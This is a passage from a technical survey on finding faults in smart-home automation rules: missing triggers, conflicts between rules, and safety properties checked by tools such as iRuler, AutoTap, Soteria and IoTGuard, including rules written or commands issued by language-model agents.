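Its suggestions can even create a new bug. For example, a rule might start when somebody presses a button, then turn a lamp off if it is on and on if it is off. The script reads the lamp's state before changing it, so the lamp is live. A run started by a change in the lamp's state would change the lamp again, so the trigger isn't redundant by Nandi and Ernst's definition. A householder who followed the suggestion to add that trigger would have a lamp that switched on and off endlessly.

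### Rules written by a language model

openHAB now offers an add-on through which assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT can operate a home. They can send direct commands, and they can create rules by filling in separate lists of triggers, conditions and actions. Any one trigger starts the rule, and the actions run only if every condition holds. If the householder allows it, conditions and actions can also contain scripts.

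Software that has a model write rules often checks the drafts in a loop like IoTGPT's, in which a validator returns errors and the model revises the draft. The openHAB add-on supports part of such a loop: with scripting enabled, the assistant can run a script before putting it into a rule, and it gets back any syntax or runtime errors. A missing trigger causes neither kind of error, and the trial run may even hide the fault, because the assistant starts the script itself without using a trigger.

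Such a loop improves only what the validator checks. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) give some of the clearest figures in *SmartHomeSecure*, though for repairing Home Assistant files rather than writing openHAB rules. Their first versions left the repair to a language model alone, and it invented fixes. They then added ordinary code that parses the file, locates the error, corrects routine defects itself and gives the model the required structure for the result. They planted errors in 100 real files and tested four models. Three of the models detected every error, and repair rates ranged from 87 to 93 per cent. A manual check found no wrong repairs among those counted as successful.

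All the planted errors were in the form of the file: general syntax, indentation, mappings (pairs of a name and a value), lists and quotation marks. Wang and colleagues also describe logic errors, such as conflicting rules and actions that can never run, but the test included none, so the Away rule would have counted as an intact file. Good results on form still matter because a rule that doesn't load never runs, but they don't show how often a model leaves out a trigger.

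Some systems also try to judge meaning. *FARM* (2026) describes a program that builds applets, each with one trigger, one action and a set of bindings that pass data between them. A language model then scores the applet from 0 to 1, based on whether the bindings make sense, whether every required field has a value and whether the applet can run without errors. If the score is below 0.5, the program tries a different selection. If the model's verdict is unreadable, fixed code checks instead that, among other things, a trigger and an action are present. A rule with only one of the two triggers it needs would pass that check. Because each applet holds only one trigger, a goal that needs two would take two applets, and none of the three criteria covers whether one applet is enough.

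In one *SMH-Bench* failure, an agent asked to start a water heater chose the right device and service but supplied only the operating mode, omitting other required values. A validator can catch this error and return it for correction. In another failure, the agent inspected sensors for the stair lights but never created the rule, so there was nothing for a validator to check.

### Applying the trigger check to an agent's rules

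The separate lists in the openHAB add-on should make TrigGen's analysis easier. The platform tests the conditions before any action runs, so every item in a condition is live, while an item that only receives a command is not. For rules without scripts, a checker therefore only has to compare the items in the conditions with the items in the triggers. This is a deduction from the documented format, and nobody has measured how well it would work on rules from an agent.

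In the example home, a householder might ask the agent to switch the heater off if the window is open and nobody is home. The agent writes a rule with the window opening as the trigger, the empty house as the condition and switching off the heater as the action. The residents open the window at breakfast and leave an hour later. The condition fails when the window opens because they are still home, and nothing triggers the rule again when they leave, so the heater runs all day with the window open. The checker would detect that the rule has a condition that depends on whether anybody is home, but no trigger for when that changes.

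Adding the last resident's departure as a second trigger introduces another error. The rule now switches off the heater whenever everyone leaves, even if the window is closed, because only the first trigger guaranteed an open window. The rule therefore needs both events as triggers and both states as conditions. If an automatic repair only added the missing trigger, the rule would pass the comparison but still behave wrongly.

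The repair may also be awkward for the agent. openHAB lists the name, description, tags, conditions and actions among the parts of a stored rule that an assistant can update, but not the triggers. To change them, the agent would probably have to create a new rule and delete the old one.

For other rules, the comparison raises a false alarm. Suppose the householder wants a chime when the doorbell rings, unless somebody is asleep. The condition depends on sleep, so the checker would propose a change in Sleeping as a trigger, and the house would chime every time somebody woke up. This rule has the same structure as the heater rule, but the householder wants something different from it. The heater should be off for as long as two states last, so a change in either one matters, while the chime should respond to a single event. Instead of changing the rule itself, a checker could ask the householder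 a question, such as "If the window is already open when you leave, should the heater go off?"

### When the model writes the action too

TrigGen treats the script as a reliable record of what the user wanted. That is reasonable if people take more care over actions than over triggers, although the forum threads suggest that they get many actions wrong too. A model usually generates the triggers, conditions and actions from a single interpretation of the request, so if that interpretation is wrong, all three can be consistent with one another but wrong.

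For example, a resident says "Lock the front door when everyone's out", and the agent takes "everyone" to mean the speaker. It writes a rule that starts when that person's phone leaves, tests whether the phone is away, and locks the door. The trigger and the condition refer to the same item, so comparing them reveals no error, and the door locks while a child is playing in the front garden. To find this error, a checker has to compare the rule with something the model didn't write, such as the original request together with the list of residents. The trigger check is still useful for slips, where the model understood the request but left out a trigger.

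A second language model could check the rule, as in *FARM*, but ordinary code seems better for the trigger comparison. In *Cracking IoT Security*, Quantrill, Khajehnouri and colleagues (2026) tested five models on openHAB rules. The models were unreliable when an error depended on how several rules fit together, especially after the rules had been rewritten in another form, while conventional analysis gave stable results on both versions. This evidence is indirect because the study looked for harmful interactions between rules, not missing triggers. Still, matching two lists of items requires no interpretation of language, and code does it the same way every time.

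The same analysis applies to scheduled actions in openHAB. The add-on stores "Turn on the office light at 7pm tonight" as a rule that has a single time trigger and deletes itself after running. Checking "Start the vacuum at three if nobody's home" for missing triggers would mean deciding whether the vacuum should also start if the last person leaves at ten past. Some householders would want that, while others have a reason for choosing three.

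A direct command has no trigger, so TrigGen's method has nothing to compare. The agent can still fail to create a rule when the householder wanted one, as SAGE did. The openHAB add-on makes this mistake easy to make with a request like "Tell me if the garage door opens". The agent can store a rule that sends a notification to the householder's phone, or it can just watch the door during the current session. If it just watches, openHAB explains, the server records the change but current assistants don't receive it as it happens. They can report it only when the user next asks, so a householder who goes to bed expecting an alert won't get one.

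The add-on can list the rules the assistant has created, so ordinary code could detect that no new rule has appeared and alert the householder before the conversation ends.

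## Conflicts between rules, and between rules and an agent's commands

TrigGen examines each rule separately, so it can't find errors that appear only when two rules run in the same home. If one rule opens the window at eight and another closes it at eight, each is complete, but together they leave the window in whichever state the platform sets last. *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Wang, Datta and colleagues, 2019) sorts such errors into six classes and presents iRuler, a checker that searches for them. The paper focuses mainly on security, since a burglar can take advantage of a rule that opens a window, but the same errors cause trouble without an attacker.

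### The graph and the six classes

iRuler represents the rules of a home as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Every trigger, condition and action is a point. Arrows lead from a rule's trigger to its condition and from the condition to its action. Further arrows join different rules: an action points to a trigger that it can set off, or to a condition that it can make true or false. A condition has the value 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. A rule without a condition gets an empty one, which is always 1.

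When a trigger occurs, iRuler follows every arrow out of it. It continues past a condition only if the condition's value is 1. P is the set of all paths iRuler can take.

In the formulas below, t, c and a are the trigger, condition and action of the rule being checked. The action a′ is the opposite of a (for example, closing the window instead of opening it), and b is an action of another rule. The examples use the invented home with six devices.

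| Class | In words | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition bypass | A path leads from the trigger to the action without passing the condition | ∃p ∈ P: t, a ∈ p and c ∉ p | One rule opens the window at eight if somebody is home, and another opens it at eight regardless |
| Condition block | Another action makes the condition false | ∀p ∈ P: ACTIVATE(b) ⇒ OFF(c) | Hall motion switches on the camera's plug if the door is locked, but another rule unlocks the door on the same motion |
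| Action revert | The action sets off its own opposite | ∃p ∈ P: ACTIVATE(a) ⇒ ACTIVATE(a′) | One rule opens the window at eight, and another closes it whenever it opens with the heater on |
| Action conflict | One trigger leads to an action and its opposite, in no fixed order | ∃p₁, p₂ ∈ P: t, a ∈ p₁ and t, a′ ∈ p₂ and p₁ ⊄ p₂ | Two rules run at eight, and one opens the window while the other closes it |
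| Action loop | The action leads back to itself | ∃p ∈ P: ACTIVATE(a) ⇒ ACTIVATE(a) | Opening the window switches the heater off, which closes the window, which switches the heater on, which opens the window |
| Action duplicate | Two different paths lead to the same action | ∃p₁, p₂ ∈ P: a ∈ p₁ and a ∈ p₂ and p₁ ≠ p₂ | One rule starts the vacuum when everyone has left, and another starts it at ten |

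The double arrow has to mean "later leads to". Under its usual logical meaning, "if a then a" is true of every action, so every action would count as a loop.

The formula for condition block covers only part of the class. Wang, Datta and colleagues also include conditions that no rule can make true. Their example is a rule that reports motion at the door while the security system is armed, in a home where no rule arms the system. Flagging that rule as blocked would often be a false alarm, because people can arm the system by hand or ask an agent to do it.

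The formula for action conflict requires both actions to start from one trigger. A wider version also allows different triggers. For example, one rule unlocks a door when a sensor detects motion, and another locks it at 11pm. These rules conflict if somebody walks past the sensor at 11pm.

Duplicate actions are usually harmless in a home, since opening an open window changes nothing. They matter when each repeat has a further effect, such as dispensing another dose of medicine or making another payment.

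### How iRuler searches

iRuler combines model checking with constraint solving. A constraint solver takes statements about unknown values and works out whether they can all be true together. "The temperature is above 30" and "the temperature is below 20" can't be. An ordinary model checker would need a separate state for every temperature, whereas iRuler can leave the temperature unknown and record only what each step requires of it.

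Wang, Datta and colleagues illustrate this with an air conditioner that switches on when the temperature T is above the chosen setting S, and off when it isn't. The search starts with the air conditioner off and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a rule that could run next, for instance the one that switches the air conditioner on, and adds that rule's requirement, T > S, to the requirements collected so far.
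2. The solver tests whether all of these requirements can hold together. If they can't, the search abandons the path.
3. If they can, the search records the new state. When nothing else can happen, it lets time pass.
4. It compares the new state with a description of the fault, and stops if they match.

iRuler runs the search with a tool called Maude. It starts from every combination of device states, because a fault may appear only if, for example, a window was already open. To shorten the search, iRuler moves the clock directly from one time mentioned in the rules to the next. It also limits the number of steps, to 15 in the published example, so it would miss a fault that takes more steps than that.

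Comparing two rules at a time takes less computation. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) describes HomeGuard, a checker that works this way. It tests whether the first rule's action can set off the second rule's trigger, then uses a solver to test whether both rules' conditions can hold together. This misses conditions that change between the two rules' runs.

*Detecting and Handling IoT Interaction Threats in Multi-Platform Multi-Control-Channel Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and Du, 2023) describes an interaction between two rules in a real flat. One rule switched a heater on at six unless the home was in energy-saving mode. The other opened the window when the temperature rose above 75°F if the home was in that mode. HomeGuard ruled out any interaction, because the home can't be in the mode and out of it at once. But someone could turn the mode on while the heater was warming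 the room, and the first rule set off the second once during a week of normal living. A search through states can find this sequence if the model of the home lets people change the mode, and the model should let an agent change it too.

Delays cause similar problems. *TAPInspector* (2021) criticizes earlier checkers for assuming that each rule finishes before the next one starts, because real rules take time and overlap.

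### Links inferred from descriptions

iRuler needs information about what an action does to link it to a trigger. IFTTT doesn't publish this information for the hundreds of services it connects. The cautious approach is to assume that every action in a service can set off every trigger in the same service. This assumption produced 6,637 links, most of them false. For example, it links SmartThings' action for locking a door to its trigger for rising humidity.

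Wang, Datta and colleagues reduced the number by analysing the one-sentence descriptions that IFTTT displays for actions and triggers, such as "This action will turn off the air conditioner" and "This trigger fires every time the air conditioner is turned off". Their program extracts the main verb and object from each sentence. It then scores how similar the two verbs are, and how similar the two objects are, using lists of numbers that represent how words occur in ordinary text. A lexical database adds relations that these scores understate, for example that a lock is part of a door. A classifier trained on hand-labelled examples then decides whether the action can set off the trigger.

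Two of the researchers spent about 45 hours going through 512 services to produce the labels. They tuned the classifier to miss as few real links as possible, because missing a link hides a fault, which is worse than the false warning caused by a false link.

They report that the program removed 72 per cent of the false links and missed 9.2 per cent of the real ones. Judging by their other error rates, 72 per cent appears to be the share of all links removed, and the share of false links removed appears to be about 78 per cent. These figures include the 374 services on which they trained the classifier, so it would probably do worse on a new service. A common mistake was to treat opposites as equivalent. Because "open" and "close" occur in similar sentences, the program may link opening a blind to a trigger for its closing.

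A checker for Home Assistant or openHAB needs less guesswork, because it can look up which device a stored rule reads and which it operates. It would still need descriptions of outside services and of any agent tool whose effects are documented only in a sentence.

### Where the 66 per cent comes from

In October 2018 Wang, Datta and colleagues collected 315,393 published IFTTT rules, called applets. The conditions inside applets are private, so they couldn't test for condition bypass or condition block. The list of applets each household has installed is also private, so they had to invent the households.

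Their main method was a random walk that started at a random applet and followed links in the graph, favouring applets that many people had installed. With each method, they made sets of between 2 and 60 rules, 50 of each size. Of the sets made by the random walk, 66 per cent contained at least one of the four remaining classes.

The 66 per cent figure doesn't estimate how many homes have a problem. A walk along links tends to collect linked rules, whereas the rules in a real home may be unrelated. The figure also combines pairs of rules with sets of 60, and larger sets have far more opportunities for error. Most of the errors were duplicates, which is unsurprising in a public catalogue where many people publish the same idea. Because the conditions were hidden, the analysis treated every action that could set off a trigger as if it would, which inflates the count. However, the count also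 leaves out two of the six classes, which lowers it.

Another method, closer to real use, treats all the applets published by one author as a single household. Almost every author had at least one error, again mostly duplicates. Excluding duplicates, about one in five authors with at least ten rules had an error. Even this figure may be too high for real homes, since people don't necessarily run everything they publish.

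Some of the combinations would be a nuisance in any home. One applet phones the user whenever an appointment is added to the calendar, and another adds an appointment whenever the user misses a call. A user who doesn't answer will keep getting calls, and the calendar will fill with appointments.

Chi and colleagues tested the approach in two occupied homes with 44 devices and 35 rules, mostly taken from app stores and public collections. They built their own version of iRuler's method and tried selected pairs of rules from every combination of starting states. The method had warned about every pair within its scope that caused a real interaction. But the predicted interaction occurred in at most a quarter of the starting states, and for one pair in 3 per cent. A static check warns once about a pair and doesn't predict that the fault will appear every day, so this is a severe way to score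 it. Still, the results suggest how often a householder would look at the home after a warning and see nothing wrong.

Condition bypass could be measured in the same homes, though not from the IFTTT data. A SmartThings rule turned on the bedroom light in response to motion, but only between 9am and 11pm, while an Alexa rule turned on the same light in response to the same motion at any hour. In one week the Alexa rule ran 461 times, and 382 of those runs bypassed the SmartThings rule's time limit.

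An agent could easily create such a pair. If a user asks it to make the bedroom light turn on when there is motion, it might write a new rule without noticing the old one. It might also write a replacement for a rule and fail to delete the original. iRuler's check for condition bypass would find the pair in either case.

### A direct command as a rule with no condition

The check can also be extended to direct commands, which can bypass a stored rule's condition. This is reasoning from the definitions, and no experiment has measured how often it happens with agents. In iRuler's graph, a direct command would be a rule whose trigger is the person's request and whose condition is empty. Suppose the example home has a rule that opens the window at eight if somebody is home. A resident at work tells the agent to open the window, and it does. The window is now open in an empty house, and nothing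 has checked the stored rule's condition.

iRuler's formula would not report this, because it requires a path that starts at the rule's own trigger, eight o'clock, and the command starts from a request. Chi and colleagues studied commands given by voice, by app and by hand, and defined four ways in which these can interfere with rules. Condition bypass isn't one of the four. They define it only for two rules with the same trigger.

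To cover commands, the formula has to leave out the trigger:

∃p ∈ P: a ∈ p and c ∉ p

This version finds the open window, but it also raises many false alarms. If a rule starts the vacuum at ten on weekdays, anyone who asks for the vacuum on a Saturday bypasses a condition. There is nothing wrong with that, because the weekday condition only describes when automatic cleaning suits the household. The condition "if somebody is home" might be a security measure, or it might be there because there is no point in airing an empty house, and the rule looks the same in both cases.

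An action described in Home Assistant's *Trigger automation* bypasses conditions more directly. It runs a stored rule without waiting for its trigger and, by default, skips the rule's conditions. It works even if the householder has turned the rule off. Home Assistant offers it for testing rules and for reusing one rule from another. Suppose a morning routine opens a window only if someone is home, and an agent with access to this action is asked to "Run the morning routine" while everyone is out. If the agent keeps the default setting, the window opens, even though the person who asked could reasonably expect the routine to include its condition.

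This case is easy to check because ordinary code can look for the action in an agent's commands and in the rules the agent writes, and change the setting so that Home Assistant tests the conditions first. The code can do this without determining what any of the conditions are for.

### When the person asked for it

One objection to treating any of this as an error is that the person asked for the window to be open, and a request made now is better evidence of what they want than a condition they wrote last year. Somebody who opens the window by hand bypasses the same condition, and nobody would call that a fault. If an agent refused the request because of a half-forgotten rule, the person would be better off opening the window by hand.

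The objection is right about conditions that only describe when an automatic action is convenient. A real restriction should apply to the state of the device rather than to one rule. If the household wants the window closed whenever nobody is home, it should state that as a property of the home. The property then applies whether a rule, a schedule or a command opened the window. The weekday condition stays in the vacuum's rule and restricts nothing else.

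A restriction on a state can yield to some commands and still have an effect. *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things* (Zave, Cheung and Yarosh, 2015) describes a front-door lock designed this way. Several features (separate functions, each responsible for one situation) can request a setting for the lock, and the lock follows the request with the highest priority. A person's request at the door has the highest priority, and a night feature, which keeps the door locked after a set hour, has the lowest.

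If somebody unlocks the door at midnight, the request overrides the night feature for a minute, then expires, and the door locks again. During the day no feature requires the door to be locked, so it stays as the person left it. This meets the objection, because the person gets through the door, and also the reply, because the restriction applies again without anyone having to remember to lock the door.

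People may find the arrangement hard to follow, though. Yarosh writes that 87 per cent of people gave the wrong answer when asked whether such a door would be locked in a common situation.

Zave and colleagues give manual control special treatment because it guarantees that a person is present. An agent weakens that guarantee, since a resident who has to be at the door to press the unlock button can message the agent from another town. The resident also may not have chosen the specific action. An agent might open a window when told "It's stuffy in here", and IoTGPT locked a door when asked to save energy.

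Existing software may not record this difference. IoTMediator, built by Chi and colleagues, passes all traffic between the devices and their platforms through one local computer. When a command arrives, it looks for a stored rule that could have sent it. If it finds none, it labels the command as coming from a phone, the web or a voice assistant. An agent's direct command would presumably get the same label, along with any priority the householder has given to people.

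A better arrangement would give the agent's command the same priority as a person's only for devices the person named. "Open the window" would then count as manual control of the window. If the agent also switched off the heater, that would count as automatic, and a stored rule could override it. The software that relays the agent's commands would also need the person's request to compare them with. Code can make that comparison when the request names a device. When it doesn't, as in "it's stuffy in here", the code could treat every action as automatic.

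### Commands and the other five classes

The remaining classes apply more directly to an agent's commands, because a command changes device states just as a rule's action does. A command can block a rule's condition, so that the rule doesn't run. Chi and colleagues describe a rule that turns on a camera when the front door opens while the home is in "Away" mode. A resident leaving for a fortnight sets the mode to "Vacation", and the camera stays off during a break-in. An agent told "We're off on holiday" might well choose the same mode, since its name fits the request better.

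A command can also start a chain of actions that the user didn't have in mind. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) gives the example of a voice request that turns on the television in a home where a rule turns off the camera whenever the television comes on.

Reverts and conflicts occur when a command and a rule send one device opposite instructions. For example, if a resident asks the agent to open a window at 9:55 and a rule closes it at 10:00, the agent's report of success stops being true after five minutes. IoTMediator gives the householder three ways to settle this. The command can cancel the rule's action, either can override the other, or the rule can wait for a set time, 30 seconds by default. IoTMediator then applies the same choice whenever the case recurs.

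A single command runs only once, so it can't form a loop by itself, but it can set off a loop among stored rules. An agent that checks its own work could also become part of a loop. Suppose a rule closes the window whenever it opens with the heater on. The agent opens the window, finds it closed, assumes the command failed and sends it again. A limit on repeated calls would stop the loop, but it would help the householder more if the agent found the rule and reported it.

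A command duplicates a rule's action when, for instance, somebody asks for coffee that a rule has already started to brew.

Checking one command takes less work than checking a whole set of rules. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, but a new command needs only 20 comparisons, plus more for any chain of rules it starts. Before the command reaches the device, the checker can test whether it triggers each stored rule, changes the rule's condition or opposes its action. A scheduled action needs the same comparisons for the time when it will run, but the result may be out of date if somebody adds a rule before then.

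IoTMediator comes closest to testing this idea. It identifies possible interactions in advance, then monitors the home for them. In the two homes, it detected every interaction in the test set with no false alarms and delayed traffic by half to three quarters of a second. But only two of the test cases involved a command, and in both the command set the home's mode. None had a person and a rule operating the same device in opposite directions, although the design covers that case.

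Commands can also conflict when a home has several agents. *S5-SHB Agent* (2026) describes a system in which specialised agents for safety, energy and other purposes may send different commands to the same device. Fixed code always gives the safety agent priority, and a language model settles the other conflicts.

### Systems that write rules and then check them

Some systems that turn speech into rules don't check for conflicts. *Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming* (2024) presents one, AwareAuto, which treats each rule separately. If a household already has a rule that closes the window when it rains, AwareAuto will still accept a request to open the window when it rains. The paper acknowledges this problem and proposes a database of existing rules to fix it.

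Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoIoT*, combined rule writing with the kind of search that iRuler uses. The householder supplies photographs or screenshots of the devices, their manuals and any preferences. A language model writes a list of rules. Its instructions define four types of conflict and tell it to avoid them:

- Two rules put one device into incompatible states.
- Two rules have opposite effects on the surroundings, for example a heater that warms a room while an open window cools it.
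- One rule's action sets off another rule directly.
- One rule's action sets off another through a combination of device states and surroundings.

AutoIoT then checks whether the model succeeded. At first Cheng and colleagues had the model write the check in Maude's language, but the code was full of syntax errors, which they attribute to a lack of Maude in the training data. They now give the model a template in Python, a much more common language. The template has three functions, which declare a device, a change that a rule makes, and the starting state of the home. The model fills these in, and ordinary code translates the result into Maude. If the search finds a conflict, the model receives the details and revises the rules.

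The model took about 20 to 42 seconds to write the code for the check, depending on the number of devices, while the search itself took milliseconds. That delay is acceptable when someone adds a new rule, but too long when they ask for a light to be turned on. If ordinary code translated rules directly from the platform's own format into Maude, most of the delay would disappear. This would also remove a weakness in the check. In AutoIoT, the model writes both the rules and the description that Maude examines, so if it describes a rule wrongly, Maude checks a different rule from the one the home will run.

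Cheng and colleagues report no detection rate. When they tried AutoIoT on ten devices, the model wrote ten rules and the search found no conflicts among them. The printed rules make that result doubtful. One switches the desk lamp off when the human body sensor detects nobody, and another makes it brighter when the door and window sensor turns on. Both can apply at about the same time. Cheng and colleagues give a very similar case as an example of a conflict, in which a desk lamp goes off when there is no motion and comes on at eight in the evening.

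One possible explanation is AutoIoT's list of incompatible states. Its example for a light bulb pairs "on" with "off" and "low" with "high", but not "off" with "high". The choice of starting state can also hide conflicts. iRuler tries every combination of starting states, while AutoIoT's template declares only one. In the template's sample code, the only rule requires the light to be on, but the light starts off and nothing turns it on, so Maude would find no conflict whatever the rule did.

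The desk-lamp rule has another fault, which no conflict check would find because it involves no other rule. In the test home, the human body sensor was in the bedroom and the desk lamp was in the living room, so somebody reading at the desk would lose the light when the bedroom emptied.

AutoIoT's four types of conflict leave out condition bypass, condition block and duplicates. AutoIoT also counts every chain as a conflict, including chains that a householder set up on purpose. It checks only the list of rules the model has just written, so it would miss a clash with a rule already stored on the platform unless somebody added that rule to the list.

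A framework for SmartThings, presented at the software-engineering conference SANER in March 2026, compares new rules with stored ones. The householder types a request, and an agent built on Gemini looks up what the devices can do and writes the rule. Before the platform accepts the rule, the framework retrieves stored rules with a similar meaning. It then reports conflicts and suggests ways to resolve them. The framework is a proof of concept, demonstrated on three kinds of conflict: direct contradictions, illogical timing and overlapping conditions.

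Searching by meaning should work well for direct contradictions. Such methods tend to treat "open" and "close" as similar, which caused errors in iRuler's classifier but helps here, because a rule that closes the window will appear near the top of the results for a rule that opens it. Chains of rules are harder to find this way. Suppose the new rule opens the window at eight, one stored rule switches the heater off when the window opens, and another starts the vacuum when the heater goes off. The vacuum will now start at eight, but the first and last rules have no device in common, so a search for similar rules could easily miss the last one. A graph would connect the two rules. Leaving the final judgement to a language model is also risky, since Quantrill and colleagues found models unreliable on errors of this kind.

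*SHACR* (2026) uses a graph to retrieve the rules, devices and links involved in a possible conflict, and a language model then explains the problem and proposes a repair. SHACR repeats the check after the repair, but only for the two rules in the original conflict. If the repaired rule closes the window at nine instead of eight, and a third rule opens it at nine, the repeated check will pass despite the new conflict. To find that conflict, SHACR would have to compare the changed rule with every other rule in the home.

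## Unsafe states written as properties of the home

Comparing rules can show that two of them conflict over the window, but not what the household wants the window to do. A household can state that directly as a safety property, such as "the window is never open while nobody is home". *AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that checks rules against such properties, repairs rules that break them, and can also write rules from the properties alone.

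### From a sentence to a formula

To find out what people would want to state, Zhang, He and colleagues surveyed 71 US owners of connected devices. Each wrote ten statements about an imagined house with 27 devices, preferably five things that should always be true and five that should never be true. Nearly all the statements fitted one of seven templates. Half the participants saw sample statements first, which changed the mix of templates considerably.

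| Template | Typical statement | Share without samples | Share with samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, always or never | The fridge is always on | 40.6% | 14.7% |
| One event, never | The thermostat never goes above 75°F | 24.1% | 14.5% |
| One state, for a length of time | The lights stay on for at least 30 seconds | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| Several states, always or never together | The washing machine and dishwasher never run together | 0.3% | 0.2% |
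| One state while others hold | The stove is always off if nobody is home | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| One event while states hold | Nobody opens the window while the air conditioning is on | 26.3% | 40.7% |
| One event soon after another | The door locks after I come in | 5.3% | 13.8% |

In AutoTap, the householder picks a template and fills in its blanks from menus of devices, states and events. The window property fits the template for constraining one state while others hold: "[the window is open] should [never] be active while [nobody is home]".

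AutoTap turns the completed sentence into a formula of linear temporal logic, a notation for describing how states follow one another. Such a formula is true or false of a whole run, meaning an endless sequence of states that the home passes through. It combines simple statements about single states, here called p and q, with a few operators:

- G p, "always p": p holds in every state of the run.
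- F p, "eventually p": p holds in at least one state.
- X p, "next p": p holds in the next state.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds at some point, and p holds in every state before that.
- p W q, "p weakly until q": the same, except that q may never happen, in which case p holds forever.

For example, "the vacuum stays docked until everyone has left" becomes docked W nobody_home. If somebody stays home all day and the vacuum stays docked, the formula is true. With U instead of W it would be false, because U also requires everyone to leave at some point.

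AutoTap uses W for deadlines. "The door should lock within 60 seconds of someone coming in" becomes G(@enter → (60#enter W @lock)). The @ sign marks an event, and 60#enter means that someone came in during the last 60 seconds. The formula requires 60#enter to stay true until the door locks, so it fails if 60 seconds pass first.

For the window, the template produces this formula:

¬F(nobody_home ∧ window_open)

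In words, there is never a state in which nobody is home and the window is open. It is therefore equivalent to say that in every state in which nobody is home, the window is closed:

G(nobody_home → window_closed)

A small change in wording leads to a different template. "The window should never be *opened* while nobody is home" describes an event, written as ¬F(nobody_home ∧ X @window_opens). This forbids opening the window while the house is empty, but it allows a family to open it at breakfast and leave it open when they go out. Among the participants who saw no samples, 26.3 per cent of statements took the event form and only 1.6 per cent took the corresponding form for states. Some of these participants may have written "opened" when they meant "open". If so, confusing events with states can cause errors in properties as well as in rules.

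### How AutoTap finds and closes the unsafe paths

AutoTap models the home's states and events as a transition system. To keep the model small, it starts with the devices that the property mentions, then adds any device that can trigger a rule operating a device already in the model, until there are no more to add. If no rule operates the window, the model needs only the window and the residents' presence, so it has four states instead of the 128 needed for the whole example home.

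Zhang, He and colleagues work through a window that must stay closed in the rain. The table applies their method to the empty house.

| Current state | After somebody arrives or the last resident leaves | After the window opens or closes |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody home, window closed | Nobody home, window closed | Somebody home, window open |
| Somebody home, window open | Nobody home, window open: property broken | Somebody home, window closed |
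| Nobody home, window closed | Somebody home, window closed | Nobody home, window open: property broken |
| Nobody home, window open | Somebody home, window open | Nobody home, window closed |

AutoTap next converts the negation of the property into a Büchi automaton, a graph that recognises every run in which the property fails. It combines this graph with the transition system so that each state also records whether the run has already broken the property. Once a run has broken a safety property, no later action, such as closing the window, can undo that. The combined graph therefore has an unbroken part and a broken part, with no path from the broken part back to the unbroken part.

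Transitions that cross into the broken part are called bridges. In the example, the two bridges are the last resident leaving while the window is open and the window opening while nobody is home.

A model checker typically reports one path that breaks the property, and somebody then has to repair the rules and run the checker again. AutoTap instead finds all the bridges in one pass and removes them. Every run that breaks the property must cross a bridge, so removing them all prevents every violation in the model. Acceptable runs never cross one, so the repair does not change them, which rules out crude solutions such as never opening the window.

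AutoTap can't stop people from leaving, so it removes a bridge by adding a rule that immediately moves the home into an acceptable state. For the example, it would produce two rules:

- When the last resident leaves, if the window is open, close it.
- When the window opens, if nobody is home, close it.

AutoTap avoids reversing the event that has just happened when it can. In the second case it has to, because the only other way to leave the unsafe state is for somebody to come home, and software can't cause that.

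If an existing rule causes the violation, AutoTap changes that rule. Suppose a rule opens the window at eight every morning. AutoTap would restrict that rule to mornings when somebody is home, so that the window doesn't open and immediately close again in an empty house. The household would still need the rule that closes the window when the last resident leaves.

### How well it worked

In a second study, Zhang, He and colleagues randomly assigned 78 people to write either rules or properties. Each person received seven of 14 household tasks. For every task, a larger share of people succeeded with properties than with rules, and the difference was statistically significant for five tasks. Most of those five needed several rules to cover every case.

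In one task, a robot vacuum got stuck on the curtain cord whenever the curtains were open. A correct solution using rules needed two, one for the vacuum starting and one for the curtains opening, and under 5 per cent of the people writing rules wrote both. A single property could also solve the task, and over 55 per cent of the people writing properties got it right. A common mistake was to choose "always occur together" for the open curtains and the running vacuum, which would start the vacuum whenever somebody opened the curtains.

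The comparison probably favours properties, because the tasks came from the statements in the first survey. Participants gave the property interface a lower average usability score than the rule interface (63.2 compared with 70.4), but the difference wasn't significant.

AutoTap then successfully wrote rules for 157 of the 158 correct sets of properties that participants had produced. The remaining set required an oven door to be both closed and locked whenever a person called Bobbie was in the kitchen. If Bobbie walks in while the door is open, the home has to close and lock it at the same time, but AutoTap looks for a single action to remove each bridge.

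To test repairs, the researchers planted errors in correct rules, such as a changed trigger or a deleted rule. AutoTap repaired 23 of the 25 faulty sets, 13 by restoring the original rules and ten by satisfying the property in a different way. It can't recover what whoever wrote the rules wanted beyond the property, so it doesn't correct an error if the changed rule still satisfies the property.

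Both failures were of the same kind. A thermostat was never supposed to exceed 80°F, but a faulty rule set it to 81°F whenever it went above 80, which triggered the same rule again. AutoTap doesn't count a state as a violation if a rule immediately moves the home out of it. Here the rule was always about to run again, so AutoTap never registered a violation.

### Checking before installation and during operation

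*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) checks SmartThings apps, small programs that work much like rules, before anyone installs them. It reads an app's source code to work out which events the app responds to and how it changes the devices. From this it builds a transition system, which a model checker tests against properties such as "the door must always be locked when the user is not home". To test apps that will run together, Soteria merges their transition systems.

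Celik and colleagues tested 65 apps against 35 properties. Nine apps broke a property on their own, all of them from a community forum and none from SmartThings' reviewed collection. Three of 28 groups of apps broke properties when the apps ran together.

The researchers confirmed each violation by hand, then asked on the forum whether the apps did what their users expected. Eight people replied, and some wanted the behavior that Soteria had flagged. One app sounded an alarm when a flood sensor found no water, so that its owner would know to water the Christmas tree. Another switched lights on and off in an empty house, which could make burglars think somebody was home. Soteria had correctly found that these apps violated its properties, but these users had not asked for those properties.

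*IoTGuard* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel, 2019) checks apps while they run. It inserts code into each app that, before the app operates a device, sends the triggering event and the intended action to a server in the home. The server compares them with its policies and with what other apps have done, then allows or rejects the action. It can also ask the householder.

In a test with 20 deliberately flawed apps and rules, IoTGuard stopped all 12 violations. In a simulated home with 65 published apps and rules, it blocked 16 unsafe states. The checks made a single app take about 17 per cent longer to run.

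### When an agent can issue any command

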